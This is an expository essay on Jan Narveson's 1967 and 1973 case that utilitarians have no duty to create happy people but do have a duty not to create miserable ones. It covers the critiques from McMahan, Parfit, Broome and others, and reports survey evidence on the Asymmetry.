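# Jan Narveson's Case for Neutrality about Creating Happy People (1967 and 1973)

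## The objection Narveson set out to answer

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about who will exist and how many people there will be. One of its oldest questions is whether the happiness a child can expect counts in favour of having it. Jan Narveson, then a philosopher at the University of New Hampshire, took up that question in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, published in *Mind* in January 1967. The paper argued that utilitarians have no duty to have a child merely because the child would be happy, though they do have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. Narveson returned to the subject in *Moral problems of population*, published in *The Monist* in 1973, with the slogan that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. *Population and Having Children Now* (2017) sums up the 1967 paper in nearly the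 same words and mentions that Narveson gave up utilitarianism several decades earlier.

### The stock objection

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick defined happiness as the surplus of pleasure over pain, with a given pain cancelling an equal pleasure.

The 1967 paper opens with what Narveson calls a stock objection to this theory. The objection is that if the theory is correct, people have a duty to have every child they can, provided that the children would be more happy than miserable. Hardly anyone believes in such a duty, so the theory looks false.

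Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, had already accepted most of the charge. He assumed that an average human life contains more pleasure than pain, and concluded that if extra people do not lower average happiness, utilitarians should make the number of people as great as possible. If extra people do lower the average, utilitarians should weigh the newcomers' happiness against what everyone else loses. Population should then grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest. Sidgwick granted that this sounds absurd to common sense, but he attributed the absurdity to the formula's show of exactness, not to the duty itself. Broad drew the same consequence more bluntly in *Five types of ethical theory* (1930), where he said that a utilitarian ought to try to enlarge a community even if this lowers its average happiness, as long as the total rises at all.

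### Total and average happiness

"The most happiness" can mean two things when the number of people varies. On the Total View, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of happiness, however many people share it. On the Average View, it is the one with more happiness per person. As an example, we can use a community of ten people, each with a happiness of 8, where 0 is a life with equal amounts of happiness and misery.

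| Outcome | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten people at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| The same ten at 8, plus a child at 5 | 85 | about 7.7 |
| The same ten at 8, plus a child at 10 | 90 | about 8.2 |
| Twenty people at 5 | 100 | 5 |

Adding a child with a happiness level of 5 makes things better on the Total View but worse on the Average View, even though the child has a decent life and nobody else gains or loses. Adding a child at level 10 makes things better on both views. The last row shows the trade that Sidgwick and Broad had in mind. It is better than the first row on the Total View, although each of the twenty people is less happy than any of the ten.

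If the same number of people will exist whatever one does, the two views rank the options the same way, because dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order. Greaves makes the general point in *Population axiology* (2017) that an answer for a fixed population does not settle the answer for a changing one. A utilitarian could therefore write at length about law, punishment and charity without having to choose between the two views.

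J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, used a choice between two universes to illustrate the distinction between average and total happiness, a distinction he credited to Antony Flew. In a 1961 passage that Narveson quotes, and that reappears in Smart's part of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), he compares a universe of one million equally happy beings with a universe of two million, each exactly as happy as those in the first. The second universe has the same average happiness but twice the total. Smart could not help preferring the larger universe, but did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise.

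On the Total View, having a child whose life holds more happiness than misery makes the outcome better, unless other people lose at least as much happiness as a result. A standard utilitarian also holds that one ought to do whatever has the best results. So a couple who could have such a child with little loss to anyone have a duty to do so. As McMahan (1981) says in *Problems of Population Theory*, on the Total View it will normally be wrong for a person to remain childless.

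The stock objection exaggerates a little. Food, space and parental patience run out, so each further child tends to reduce other people's happiness more, and at some point that loss exceeds the happiness in the child's own life. Sidgwick's formula therefore reaches a maximum at some population size. Smart likewise thought that a utilitarian who values total happiness could have strong arguments for birth control, but would need more of them than one who values the average. McMahan's milder version is still a serious objection for anyone who thinks that childless couples do nothing wrong.

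Moving to the Average View does not help much either, because it removes the duty to have the child at 5 but leaves a duty to have the child at 10. Narveson rejects both duties, so he finds it "somewhat misleading" to describe his preferred kind of utilitarianism as a concern for average happiness.

### Duty, reason and value

Someone who thinks the couple may stay childless could be denying any of these three claims: that the couple have a duty to create the happy child, that they have even a slight moral reason to, or that the child's life would in itself make the world better.

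Denying the duty commits one to less than the other options do. Someone can believe that a happy child makes the world better, and even that this is some reason to have one, and still think that people may choose not to. Greaves mentions two ways to deny the duty: other reasons may easily override the reason to have the child, and morality may not require people always to bring about the best outcome.

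John Broome, discussing such a couple in 1994, thinks that common opinion goes further, holding that the couple has no reason to have the child that their own interests would need to outweigh. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends a claim of this sort about moral reasons. Broome (2005) puts the matter in terms of value: a new person may be good or bad for others, but the goodness of the person's own life "does not count ethically".

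The stock objection is only about duty, but a utilitarian cannot easily deny the duty alone. If one must always do what has the best results, then any improvement in the world is a reason to act, and that reason becomes a duty unless something outweighs it. So if a happy child makes the world better, the couple must have the child unless somebody would be worse off as a result. This is probably why Narveson makes all three denials in the 1967 paper. He argues that there is no duty to have the child, writes that there is "no moral reason for bringing him into existence", and says on the last page that a universe with people in it would not, as such, be morally better than one without them.

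### What the 1967 paper puts in place first

Narveson starts by separating the direct effects of having a child, which are on that child's happiness, from the indirect effects, which are on the happiness of everyone else, such as the parents or people who benefit from the child's later work. If a couple knew that their son would bring peace to the world, they would have a good reason to have him, but the reason would be his effect on other people. Narveson suspects that the stock objection seems plausible because people confuse the two kinds of effect. That seems fair, since happy children usually are good for the people around them, and it is hard to imagine a happy child without thinking of this.

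Narveson accepts that a child's indirect effects on other people can be reasons for or against having it. A fairly large population can sustain industry, art galleries and concert halls, while an overcrowded one runs short of food, parkland and solitude. Such effects can even create duties. He thinks a couple has no right to have a child who would be a burden on the public. There might also be a duty to have children if the existing population would suffer unless it grew, though he expects that situation to be extremely rare. He is therefore defending only the narrow claim that the child's own happiness, apart from any effects on others, cannot make having the child a duty.

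According to Narveson, the objection misreads the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Those who press it assume that happiness is a mental state and that we are obliged to produce as much of it as possible. On Narveson's reading, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" means that everyone should be as happy as possible or, in logical form, that for every person x, x should be as happy as possible. This is equivalent to a conditional: if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. The conditional gives no reason to create more people, just as "if you have a dog, feed it" gives no reason to get a dog.

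"Exists" here can include existing in the future. Milton Goldinger read Narveson as limiting moral concern to people already alive, but Parfit points out in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) that the 1967 paper refers to people whenever they may live. Parfit adds that Narveson could say our acts can benefit or injure future people, provided that their existence does not depend on those acts.

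Whether Bentham and Mill held the conditional view is harder to settle. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2026), argues that they held something like it. The early utilitarians supported limits on family size, and on his reading they counted the people alive and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical extra people. He says Sidgwick then changed the theory. Chris Bertram replied under the post that there is no clear line between the children who would actually be born and hypothetical extra people, because policies affect which children are born. The early utilitarians' support for small families is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they believed that unchecked population growth would push most people down to subsistence. If life at subsistence is miserable enough, a believer in the Total View would want small families too.

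The conditional also gives no guidance when one person can be happier only at another's expense, which is the usual situation. A utilitarian will handle such cases by adding up gains and losses, which reintroduces sums. For Narveson, though, these must be gains and losses to people, and his remaining preliminary is meant to ensure this.

Narveson starts from the common belief that, on the utilitarian theory, anyone who likes jam has a duty to eat it. He calls this nonsense. Calling an act a duty means that one may not do the opposite, but a "duty" to do whatever one likes rules nothing out, since a person who preferred the opposite could do that instead. He concludes that, for the classical utilitarian, duties arise only from the effects of our actions on other people. It follows, he says, that for any duty one must be able to say whose happiness is in question. If there is no such person,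 we have "no moral material to work on" and may do as we like.

Many utilitarians would object to Narveson's restriction to other people. Smart, for example, insists that an agent counts for neither more nor less than anybody else, so the agent's own pleasure also goes into the calculation. This correction does little damage to Narveson's answer to the stock objection. That answer requires a duty to arise on somebody's account, and the agent could be one of the people who count.

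### Person-affecting and impersonal principles

That requirement commits Narveson to what Parfit calls a person-affecting principle, which judges acts by whether they make particular people better or worse off. An impersonal principle judges acts by how much happiness results, whoever has it. Parfit's example of a person-affecting principle is "It is better to do what affects people for the better", and his example of an impersonal one is "We ought to increase happiness". The Total View and the Average View are both impersonal. According to McMahan, Narveson's early papers contain the first explicit commitment to a person-affecting utilitarianism.

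People have used the term in different senses ever since. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, shows that some of these senses are too weak to conflict with the Total View. One is the idea that everything good is located in some individual's life, which a believer in the Total View can accept, since all happiness is somebody's. The stronger version is comparative. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, state it as the claim that if one outcome is better than another, it is better for at least one individual in one of the two outcomes.

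We can apply that to Smart's universes by supposing that the million people in the smaller universe also live in the larger one and are equally happy in both. Then if the larger universe is better, it must be better for the second million, which is possible only if existing can be better for a person than never existing.

A single child raises the same difficulty. The child would be one of the "other people" whose happiness is in question, so Narveson's preliminaries have not yet ruled out a duty to have the child for the child's own sake. Parfit notes that the person-affecting form is an alternative to the Total View only if we assume that conceiving a person cannot affect that person for the better. Without that assumption, it may lead to the Total View itself.

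## Why a child's expected happiness creates no duty to have the child

To answer the stock objection, Narveson has to show that a couple cannot owe it to a child to have that child. He argues for this in sections II to IV of the 1967 paper, starting with a point about language.

### Names and descriptions

Suppose a couple reason that if x were born, x would be happy, and therefore x ought to be born. Their unstated premise is the utilitarian principle. Narveson asks what could replace x, and thinks there are only two candidates, a proper name and a description.

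The conclusion makes no sense if it names the child, as in "Hiram Jones ought to be born". If the name refers to somebody, he has already been born and there is nothing left to decide. If it refers to nobody, it isn't working as a name. This holds even if Jones lives in the future, because whenever he lives, it is true of him that he was born. Narveson allows that we can ask afterwards whether someone should have been born, and thinks that Churchill should have been and Hitler should not. But before conceiving Churchill, his mother could not have asked whether to give birth to him in the way that she could later ask whether to spank him.

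The sentence makes sense with a description, such as "someone who would bring peace to the world", but then the reason to have the child concerns only indirect effects.

This does little to support Narveson's conclusion. The couple don't need a name for the child to ask whether to have one, since their question is about what they themselves should do. Narveson also considers the statement "our boy, if born, would be very happy", which does concern direct effects, and he does not call it nonsense. He says that the principle of utility does not let us infer "we ought to produce him" from it. So the argument has to rest on what that principle requires.

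### Fervia

Narveson holds that the principle of utility applies only to increases and decreases in the general happiness, but there is a simple argument that having a happy child increases it. Suppose N people have a total happiness of H, and their average happiness, H/N, is 1. (The paper misprints the average as N/H, which makes no difference here because N and H are equal.) If a couple has a child with a happiness of 2, the average becomes (H + 2)/(N + 1), which for a population of 100 is 102/101, or about 1.01. The average has gone up, so it seems that people are happier.

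Narveson thinks this is a fallacy, and explains it with an imaginary country called Fervia. The king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon become part of Fervia. Narveson gives no figures, but we can suppose there are 100 Fervians with a happiness level of 1 and 50 Martians with a level of 4.

| Group | People | Total happiness | Average |
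| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fervians before the union | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Martians before the union | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| Fervians after the union | 150 | 300 | 2 |

The Fervian average doubles, but none of the original Fervians is any happier. The king used "Fervians" for 100 people when he made the announcement and for 150 people when he calculated the result. A couple who argue from the average also change who is counted. Their child raises the average by joining the group, while the happiness of the other 100 people stays at 1.

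This is a good reply to someone who argues from averages, but it works less well against the Total View. The Martians were just as happy on Mars, so the total for both peoples is 300 before and after the union. A believer in the Total View can agree that the king is a fraud. A birth is different because it raises the total from 100 to 102, and Narveson still needs a reason to ignore that increase.

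### Is the child happier for having been born?

The extra happiness belongs to the child, so Narveson asks whether the child has gained. We can check this for the Martians, who were at 4 both before and after the union, but not for the child. Narveson says that neither "yes" nor "no" is a sensible answer to whether the child is "happier as a result of being born". "Happier" compares two things, and here one of them is missing, because the child was not at a lower level before birth and there is no unborn version of the child to compare with.

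The whole argument is then:

1. There is a moral reason to do something only if it would change somebody's happiness.
2. Indirect effects aside, having a child does not change the happiness of anyone else.
3. It does not change the child's own happiness, because there is no other level to compare it with.
4. So, indirect effects aside, there is no moral reason to have the child.

In the 1967 paper, Narveson mostly compares a person's situation before and after. He does the same in 2017, when he says that if there was no person at the earlier time, "we have lost our comparator". This before-and-after comparison is too narrow as a general account of benefit, because a drug that stops a disease from getting worse clearly benefits the patient, even though it may leave the patient no better off than before.

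The natural repair is a comparative view of benefit, on which an act benefits someone only if that person would otherwise have been worse off. McMahan finds Narveson relying on this view in a 1978 paper. The drug now counts as a benefit, but conception still does not, because if the couple had not conceived, there would have been no child who was worse off.

### Smart's two universes

One objection to the argument is that the world can be better even if nobody in it has gained. Narveson takes Smart's preference for a universe of two million happy beings over a universe of one million as an example. He accepts that a kind person might share the preference, but denies that it has any moral weight. Apart from indirect effects, he writes, "how large a population you like is purely a matter of taste". That is why Smart did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. People who think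 they have a duty to enlarge the population because they prefer large populations are claiming a duty to do what they like, which is the same mistake as the one about jam.

Smart has a fair answer in *Utilitarianism for and against*. He says that the basic utilitarian principle itself expresses a feeling, benevolence, and that a utilitarian must in the end rely on readers who share it. He expects nearly all of them to prefer a million people living well to ten thousand living equally well. If that preference is only a taste because it rests on feeling, then so is the wish that existing people be happy, and Smart's utilitarianism has no moral content left. Narveson therefore needs some other difference between the preference and the wish.

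For Narveson, moral reasons depend on there being people to benefit or injure. He thinks that someone who wants more people for the sake of more happiness is telling us to go out of our way to create new duties for ourselves. Yet although we ought to keep the promises we make, nobody thinks we ought to make as many as possible so that we can keep them.

The comparison with promises, which Frick later built on, shows that a duty can be conditional in this way, but it does not show that our reasons to care about happiness are conditional. Keeping a promise matters because somebody has made one, and a world with twice as many kept promises does not seem better for that. Smart and Narveson disagree about whether the same is true of happy lives. McMahan finds a similar weakness in an essay by Gregory Kavka, who used promises to argue against adding people when this would leave us less able to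 help those already here. Kavka also believed that extra happy people have value, and McMahan points out that the comparison then fails, since we see no such value in extra promises.

Narveson also imagines a universe in which everyone is perfectly happy through their own efforts, so nobody has a moral reason to do anything. He says his opponents would have to rank it below a universe in which people need help, and perhaps rank that one below a universe with suffering to relieve. This is unfair to them, because a believer in the Total View values happiness, not occasions for doing good. They would rank the self-sufficient universe highest unless another contained more happiness.

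Because Narveson thinks duties depend on there being people, he concludes that the existence of a human race has no moral point as such. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) describes a case in which everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when they die. If they all prefer this, it is worse for nobody. On Narveson's 1967 view, they have done nothing wrong and the outcome is no worse than if humanity had continued. Parfit thinks it would very probably be much worse, given what later generations could achieve over millions of years. Narveson would presumably treat Parfit's judgement as a matter of taste as well, but many people will find that harder to accept here than in the case of one couple.

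### Compared with what, or with whom?

The other way to resist the argument is to say that the child does gain. Narveson had asked "with whom, or with what" we are comparing the child's happiness. In a note to his 1976 paper, Parfit points out that "with whom" and "with what" are separate questions, and that each suggests a different argument.

If we cannot compare life with nonexistence, as the question "with what?" suggests, then we cannot benefit people by saving their lives either. A woman we rescue from drowning is not happier than she would have been if she had drowned, because the dead have no level of happiness. A principle about affecting people for better or worse seems inadequate if it cannot count her rescue as a benefit.

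Asking "with whom?" avoids this problem. If we had let the woman drown, there would have been someone we failed to save, but if a couple do not conceive, there is no one they failed to conceive. Parfit replies that this shows at most that *not* conceiving harms no one. It does not show that conceiving benefits no one, because if the couple do conceive, there is a child who may have benefited. Parfit notes that Narveson conceded in 1973 that in this case there is "no failure of reference".

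On the comparative view, Narveson can treat saving a life as a benefit without treating conception as one. Broome (2005) says in *Should We Value Population?* that the benefit of staying alive is the difference between how good your life will be overall if you go on living and how good it will be if you die now. If we rescue a woman from drowning at 30 and she lives to 80, her life contains 80 good years instead of 30. Both are possible lives of hers, so we don't have to compare living with being dead. Someone who never exists has no life to compare. McMahan repairs Narveson's argument in much the same way, saying that death is usually worse for a person than going on living, but there is no one for whom never being conceived is worse.

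This argument does not address the child who does come into existence. To deny that this child has benefited, Narveson must hold that someone benefits only if the alternative would have been worse for that same person.

### Good without being better

McMahan suggested in 1981 that we could give up that requirement. "Better for" compares two things, so perhaps conception cannot be better for the child, but it may still be *good* for the child if the life is a good one. At the time, he claimed only that Narveson's view was not obviously true. In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (2013), he says more definitely that creating someone with a life well worth living gives that person a noncomparative benefit, and that we have a moral reason to give such benefits.

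Parfit took the same position in 2017 and illustrated it with friendship. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship is good because of what it is like in itself, whereas a sports team is good only in comparison with the teams it can beat. If a happy life is good in the same way as friendship, then coming to have one can be a benefit even though never existing would not have been worse.

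Arrhenius and Rabinowicz go further and argue that existing can be *better* for a person than never existing. Broome had called this impossible because it would imply that never existing would have been worse for her, when there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. They reply that this does not follow, because "better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and can hold only if the person exists. Since she does exist, we can say that her nonexistence *is* worse for her without saying that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed. To decide which state is better for her, we can imagine which one a guardian angel would prefer for her sake. They admit that this may be circular as a definition, if preferring something "for her sake" just means caring only about what is better for her.

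Narveson had tried to resist such arguments in 1978. He said that measuring the benefit of conception would require giving never existing a value of zero, which treats "someone" who was never born as a person who is neither happy nor unhappy. McMahan answers that we can start adding from zero simply because there was no happiness or misery before the life began, and that this zero doesn't describe anyone's condition.

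Narveson also thought that even if conception were a benefit, it would be a small one, since most of a person's happiness comes from what parents and others do later. He was following the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who compared conception to one vote in an election where a candidate needs 100 votes and gets exactly 100. Sumner gave each vote a hundredth of the credit. McMahan objects that without any one of those votes the candidate is not elected, and without conception the child has none of its happiness. That seems right, and it further weakens Narveson's case. If conception is a benefit at all, it is as large as all the good in the child's life minus all the bad.

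Narveson's best reply is to admit that the child may receive a benefit but deny that anyone has a claim to it. If the couple stay childless, no one is deprived of it. McMahan suspects that Narveson was relying on something like this reply, since Narveson sometimes argues that a child who never exists cannot be worse off. The reply requires no theory about whether existence can be good for people. It also fits the comparison with promises, because a reason to benefit people might apply only to people who will exist anyway.

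### Which conclusion survives

The reply just given supports the claim that there is no duty to have the child, but gives weaker support to the claim that there is no reason to. Parfit agrees that failing to create someone gives nobody a cause for regret, but creating someone with a good life gives that person a reason to be grateful. He thinks avoiding complaints may matter more than earning gratitude, but only as a matter of degree. Someone who accepts that being created can benefit a person, but sees no reason to provide that benefit, has to show that our concern for people's happiness is conditional in the way that promising is. Narveson makes this comparison but doesn't argue that it applies to happiness.

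The claim that the child's life makes no difference to the value of the world is even harder to defend. Broome describes one argument for it, which starts from the premise that a couple who stay childless do nothing wrong. If we must always choose the best outcome, as utilitarians hold, it follows that an extra happy person is not valuable. Anyone who thinks that we may sometimes choose a less good outcome can reject this argument.

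Narveson's own argument relies on the principle that nothing is better unless it is better for somebody. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz test this principle with two futures that are equally good for everyone alive now. In one, all the later people have excellent lives, while in the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. If existence is neither better nor worse for anyone than never existing, then the excellent future is better for nobody, and the principle implies that it is not better. Hardly anyone could believe that, and Parfit's identity objection raises the same difficulty for ordinary policies. Narveson could still say that extra happiness has no value, but he would need a different argument.

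Narveson's later position is close to this result. In 2017 he still holds that nobody receives life as a benefit, because no one exists beforehand to receive it. But when he asks whether a child's expected happiness is in itself a good reason to have the child, he answers "of course!" He says that people leading good lives are normally a good thing, and that their happiness is a reason, as far as it goes, for bringing them into existence. He still rejects, however, any moral demand, backed by the threat of punishment, that people have children because the children would be happy.

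## Why a child's expected misery is a reason not to have the child

Narveson's argument about happy children seems to apply to miserable ones too. If being born does not make a happy child happier, because there is no other level of happiness to compare with, then it does not make a miserable child less happy either. Yet in section V of the 1967 paper, Narveson argues that a couple who can predict that their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it. He admits that this looks "rather peculiar" after what he has just said, and tries to explain it through the logic of duties.

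### How people keep and break duties

Narveson holds that every particular duty follows from a general principle. He suggests that utilitarians accept the principles that we should not inflict suffering on anyone and that we should relieve it where it exists. He writes the second as a conditional: for every person y, if y is suffering, we should reduce y's suffering.

In logic, "every F is G" is equivalent to "everything is either not F or G". So we keep the duty of relief if we help those who suffer or if nobody is suffering. We break it only if someone exists who is suffering and whom we have failed to help.

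Suppose we have a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. Jones does not break this duty by staying childless, because he has no son whom he is failing to make as happy as possible. But suppose the Smiths know that any child of theirs would inherit a disease that causes lifelong pain. If they have a child, that child will be miserable and they could have prevented it, whereas if they have none, there is no child whose misery they failed to prevent.

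The logic is sound, but the result depends on which duties we start with. "Every citizen should plant a tree" is also a general principle, and a citizen who plants nothing breaks it, although there is no neglected tree. Likewise, a childless couple would break the principle that everyone who can have a happy child should do so. Narveson needs his earlier assumption that every duty arises on somebody's account to exclude such principles. Believers in the Total View reject that assumption, so the logic of duties cannot persuade them. It does show that someone who accepts the assumption can consistently hold both of Narveson's verdicts.

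### Why Narveson needs a duty to prevent suffering

Narveson cannot say that the Smiths inflict suffering on their child by having it, because he thinks that if you cannot make someone happy by bearing him, you cannot make him miserable that way either. Parents who live in a slum may inflict suffering later, by underfeeding the child or exposing it to disease and filth, and they could have avoided this by not having the child. But the Smiths may be devoted parents whose child is in pain whatever they do.

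The duty of relief doesn't cover the Smiths' case either. Narveson treats it as a duty to try to reduce suffering, and the Smiths may try as hard as anyone could. They failed instead to prevent the suffering, and by the end of the section Narveson speaks of a duty to "prevent suffering and relieve it".

Most people accept a duty to prevent suffering, but they usually think of measures such as vaccines, which leave somebody better off. The Smiths can prevent their child's suffering only by not having the child, and on Narveson's account that leaves nobody better off. He therefore treats the misery as bad in itself, whether or not preventing it would be better for anyone, but he does not treat happiness as good in this way.

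Another question is how much expected suffering is enough to make having a child wrong. Nearly every life contains some suffering, so a strict duty to prevent it would forbid nearly every birth. Narveson raises a similar objection to a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, since parents would violate it by having any child who was less happy than possible. He denies that utilitarians have such a duty, but this is hard to reconcile with his own formula that every person should be as happy as possible.

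Narveson avoids the objection himself only if he means that the child's life would be bad on the whole, as his examples suggest. But then the happiness in a life must be weighed against the suffering in it. So a child's expected happiness could remove a reason not to have the child, even if it can never be a reason to have one.

### The practical verdicts

In section VI, Narveson draws some practical conclusions that he says he cannot defend there. A couple have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable or who would substantially reduce other people's happiness. The public may prohibit births that would burden it. In the rare case where the public needs more people in order to avoid suffering, it could perhaps punish those who can help but refuse. Otherwise, couples may do as they like.

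These verdicts are harsher than they may sound, because for Narveson a duty is something people should be constrained to do. One of his examples of a couple who should not have children is a pair of "poverty-stricken unemployables". Someone could agree that expected misery is a strong reason not to have a child and still object to letting the public enforce a duty not to have one.

### Vetter's conclusion

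Vetter (1969) concluded in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics* that, as far as the child's own welfare is concerned, it is morally preferable not to have children. He accepted Narveson's claims that there is a duty not to have an unhappy child but no duty to have a happy one, and pointed out that no couple can be certain which they would have. The couple's options are as follows.

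| | The child would be happy | The child would be unhappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have the child | No duty fulfilled or violated | Duty violated |
| Do not have the child | No duty fulfilled or violated | Duty fulfilled |

Not having a child is as good as having one who would be happy, and better than having one who would be unhappy. So not having the child is never worse and may be better, however small the risk of unhappiness. Vetter recommended childlessness even after taking the parents' happiness into account. In a 1971 passage that Knutsson (2024) quotes with approval, Vetter added that if humanity ceased to exist, "all suffering is extinguished perfectly".

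Many philosophers would take this as a reason to reject the premises. According to Knutsson, Timothy Sprigge wrote in 1968 that it would be absurd if having children were almost bound to be wrong, and Frick wrote in 2014 that such a conclusion would be "a serious strike against" a view that led to it. Vetter answered that an ethical theory can be acceptable even if it does not permit having children.

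Narveson can reply that his duty applies only when a couple can predict that the child would be miserable. This avoids a general duty to stay childless, but Vetter claimed only that childlessness is morally preferable. Narveson could also say that what a child means to its parents outweighs a small risk of misery. But the couple would then be exposing the child to a risk entirely for other people's benefit, since on his view the child's own good prospects count for nothing. Most parents would say that those prospects make the risk acceptable. If they are right, a good chance of happiness can outweigh a small chance of misery, and Vetter's table leaves out a reason for having the child.

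### McMahan's dilemma

In his 1981 review essay, McMahan named Narveson's pair of claims "the Asymmetry". On this view, there is a strong moral reason not to create a person if their life would be worse than no life at all, but the fact that a person's life would be worth living is no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create them. McMahan thought that the Asymmetry matches common sense, but doubted that Narveson's theory could support it.

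Narveson's theory considers only how acts affect people for better or worse. If conceiving a child cannot affect the child for better or worse, then neither its happiness nor its misery bears on whether to conceive it. If conceiving a child can affect it for the worse, then its misery counts, but it seems that conceiving a child can also affect it for the better, so its happiness counts too. In either case, the theory does not support both of Narveson's claims, that a child's expected misery is a reason not to conceive it and that its expected happiness is no reason to conceive it.

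McMahan was responding to Narveson's 1978 essay "Future People and Us", which proposes three principles:

1. We ought not to add people at the expense of those who will exist anyway, even if total happiness would rise.
2. We ought to add people if the benefit to everyone except the newcomer exceeds the cost to everyone including the newcomer, by more than the net benefit of any alternative that adds no one.
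3. Within these limits the choice is up to the parents, but if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one, other things being equal.

Principle 2 creates the Asymmetry because it counts the newcomer's misery but not the newcomer's happiness. Suppose a child would bring other people gains of 10 and losses of 4. If the child's own life would contain a surplus of 50 units of happiness, we ignore the 50 and compare 10 with 4, so the couple ought to have the child unless some alternative has a net benefit of 6 or more. If the child's life would instead contain a surplus of 20 units of misery, the losses rise to 24 and there is no longer a case for having the child. The principle also goes well beyond the 1967 paper, in which people could have a duty to have children only if the population would otherwise suffer.

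McMahan objects that Narveson is not entitled to talk of a "cost" to the newcomer. If "cost" means that coming into existence harms the child, Narveson contradicts his claim, in the same essay, that conception cannot be a harm. If it means only that the world contains more misery, Narveson has adopted an impersonal principle.

### Does a wrong need a victim?

McMahan thinks Narveson overlooked this problem because he was relying on a different idea, that an act cannot be wrong unless it is worse for some actual person, who can then complain about it. If a couple have a miserable child, that child can complain, but if they do not have a happy child, no one exists to complain.

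This requirement supports both halves of the Asymmetry only if being created can be bad for a person. Narveson would then have to give up his claim that conception neither benefits nor harms the child, and with it his original argument that a happy child gains nothing. He could do without both, because the lack of a complainant would explain why childless couples do nothing wrong.

Narveson's statement that "duties must always be duties to someone" is not quite the principle he needs, because if the Smiths do their duty and have no child, there is nobody to whom they owed it. McMahan suggests saying instead that every violation of a duty wrongs someone.

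It is less clear why we should accept the complainant requirement. McMahan contrasts it with a broader principle, on which an act is worse for people whenever an alternative would have been better for people. On the broader principle, staying childless can be worse for people even though no one exists to complain, because having the child would have been better for the child. If conception benefits a child by all the net happiness in its life, this principle has the same implications as the Total View. Both principles are about what is better or worse for people, so a general concern for people is not a reason to choose one over the other. The complainant requirement also doesn't support the last part of principle 3, because a couple who have the less happy of two possible children have not made that child worse off (Parfit's identity objection).

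Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, defended the Asymmetry in a similar way. He argued that creating a miserable person is wrong because of the misery an actual person will suffer if we do it, not because of a threat to a merely possible person. As McMahan reports, Bennett's rule is that whether an act is obligatory depends only on the welfare of people who would exist if the act were *not* performed.

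Under the rule, a child's expected happiness can't make it obligatory for a couple to have the child, because if they don't, the child will never exist and its happiness doesn't count. But expected misery is a reason not to have the child, because if they do, the child will exist and its misery counts.

Bennett's main reason for the rule was that it is harmless. McMahan denies this because the identity objection applies to the rule as well. Bennett also thought that his opponents made a philosophical mistake in regretting happiness that belongs to nobody. McMahan replies that when we welcome a couple's decision not to have a miserable child, we welcome the absence of misery that belongs to nobody. Bennett can answer that the misery would belong to somebody if the couple had the child, but so would a happy child's happiness, so this answer does not explain why only misery should count.

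### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick's defence of the Asymmetry starts from the claim that "our reasons to confer well-being on people are conditional on their existence" (quoted in Spears 2019, *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*). We can read this as a reason to make sure that anyone we create has a good life. A couple can satisfy it by having a happy child or no child, but not by having a child who is bound to be miserable.

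The structure resembles that of Narveson's conditional duties, but it also implies the stronger claim that a child's expected happiness is no reason at all to have the child. It doesn't require someone who could complain, or a theory about whether existence can benefit people. But it relies on the comparison with promises, which doesn't show whether our reasons to care about happiness are conditional in the same way.

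Frick's view also has a theoretical drawback. Spears notes that Frick has to give up the principle that a ranking of two options should not depend on which other options are available. Economists normally rely on this principle when they rank outcomes for society. Frick may see no reason to keep it, because he makes the comparison between outcomes depend on our reasons for choosing one over another under certain conditions. Someone who thinks the value of an outcome is settled before anyone chooses will find this hard to accept.

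### What people say when asked

If common sense does not accept the Asymmetry, there is less reason to accept these drawbacks. Spears tested whether it does by asking Americans online about a couple with two children who were deciding whether to have a third. Participants judged whether various facts would count morally for having the child, against having it, or not at all. One was that the child would have an especially happy life, and another was that it would have a life of suffering not worth living.

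In the first version, with 232 participants, 74% said that both facts mattered and 12.5% gave the answers that fit the Asymmetry. In a second version, with 186 participants and a nine-point scale, the figures were 75% and 15%. Spears excluded people who gave perverse answers, such as that a happy life counts against having the child.

In another experiment, with 426 participants, Spears randomly assigned the child a quality of life from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the share of participants who counted the child's quality of life in favour of having the child by about 5 percentage points, and lowered the share who counted it against by about 9. This fits a weaker Asymmetry, in which happiness counts for less than misery, although the points on the scale may not represent equal amounts of welfare.

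Spears suggests that the Asymmetry is a quick intuition that people give up when they reflect. In the first version, 68% of participants said that a child's expected happiness and expected misery both mattered when the question about the happy child came first, compared with 80% when the miserable child came first. The order mainly affected the answers of people who did badly on a test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. This is weak evidence, since people who have just said that misery matters may want their next answer to be consistent.

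These questions of Spears's were about reasons, not about whether the couple would be doing something wrong by staying childless. People who count happiness as a reason to have a child may therefore still agree with Narveson that there is no duty to create happiness.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about value instead. Participants imagined adding one person to a world, at either +100 (the greatest possible happiness) or −100 (the worst possible suffering), and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The first study below had 157 participants, and the study that compared an empty world with a full one had 369.

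| World before the addition | Add a person at +100 | Add a person at −100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One million people at 0 | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people at 0 | 4.74 | 3.14 |

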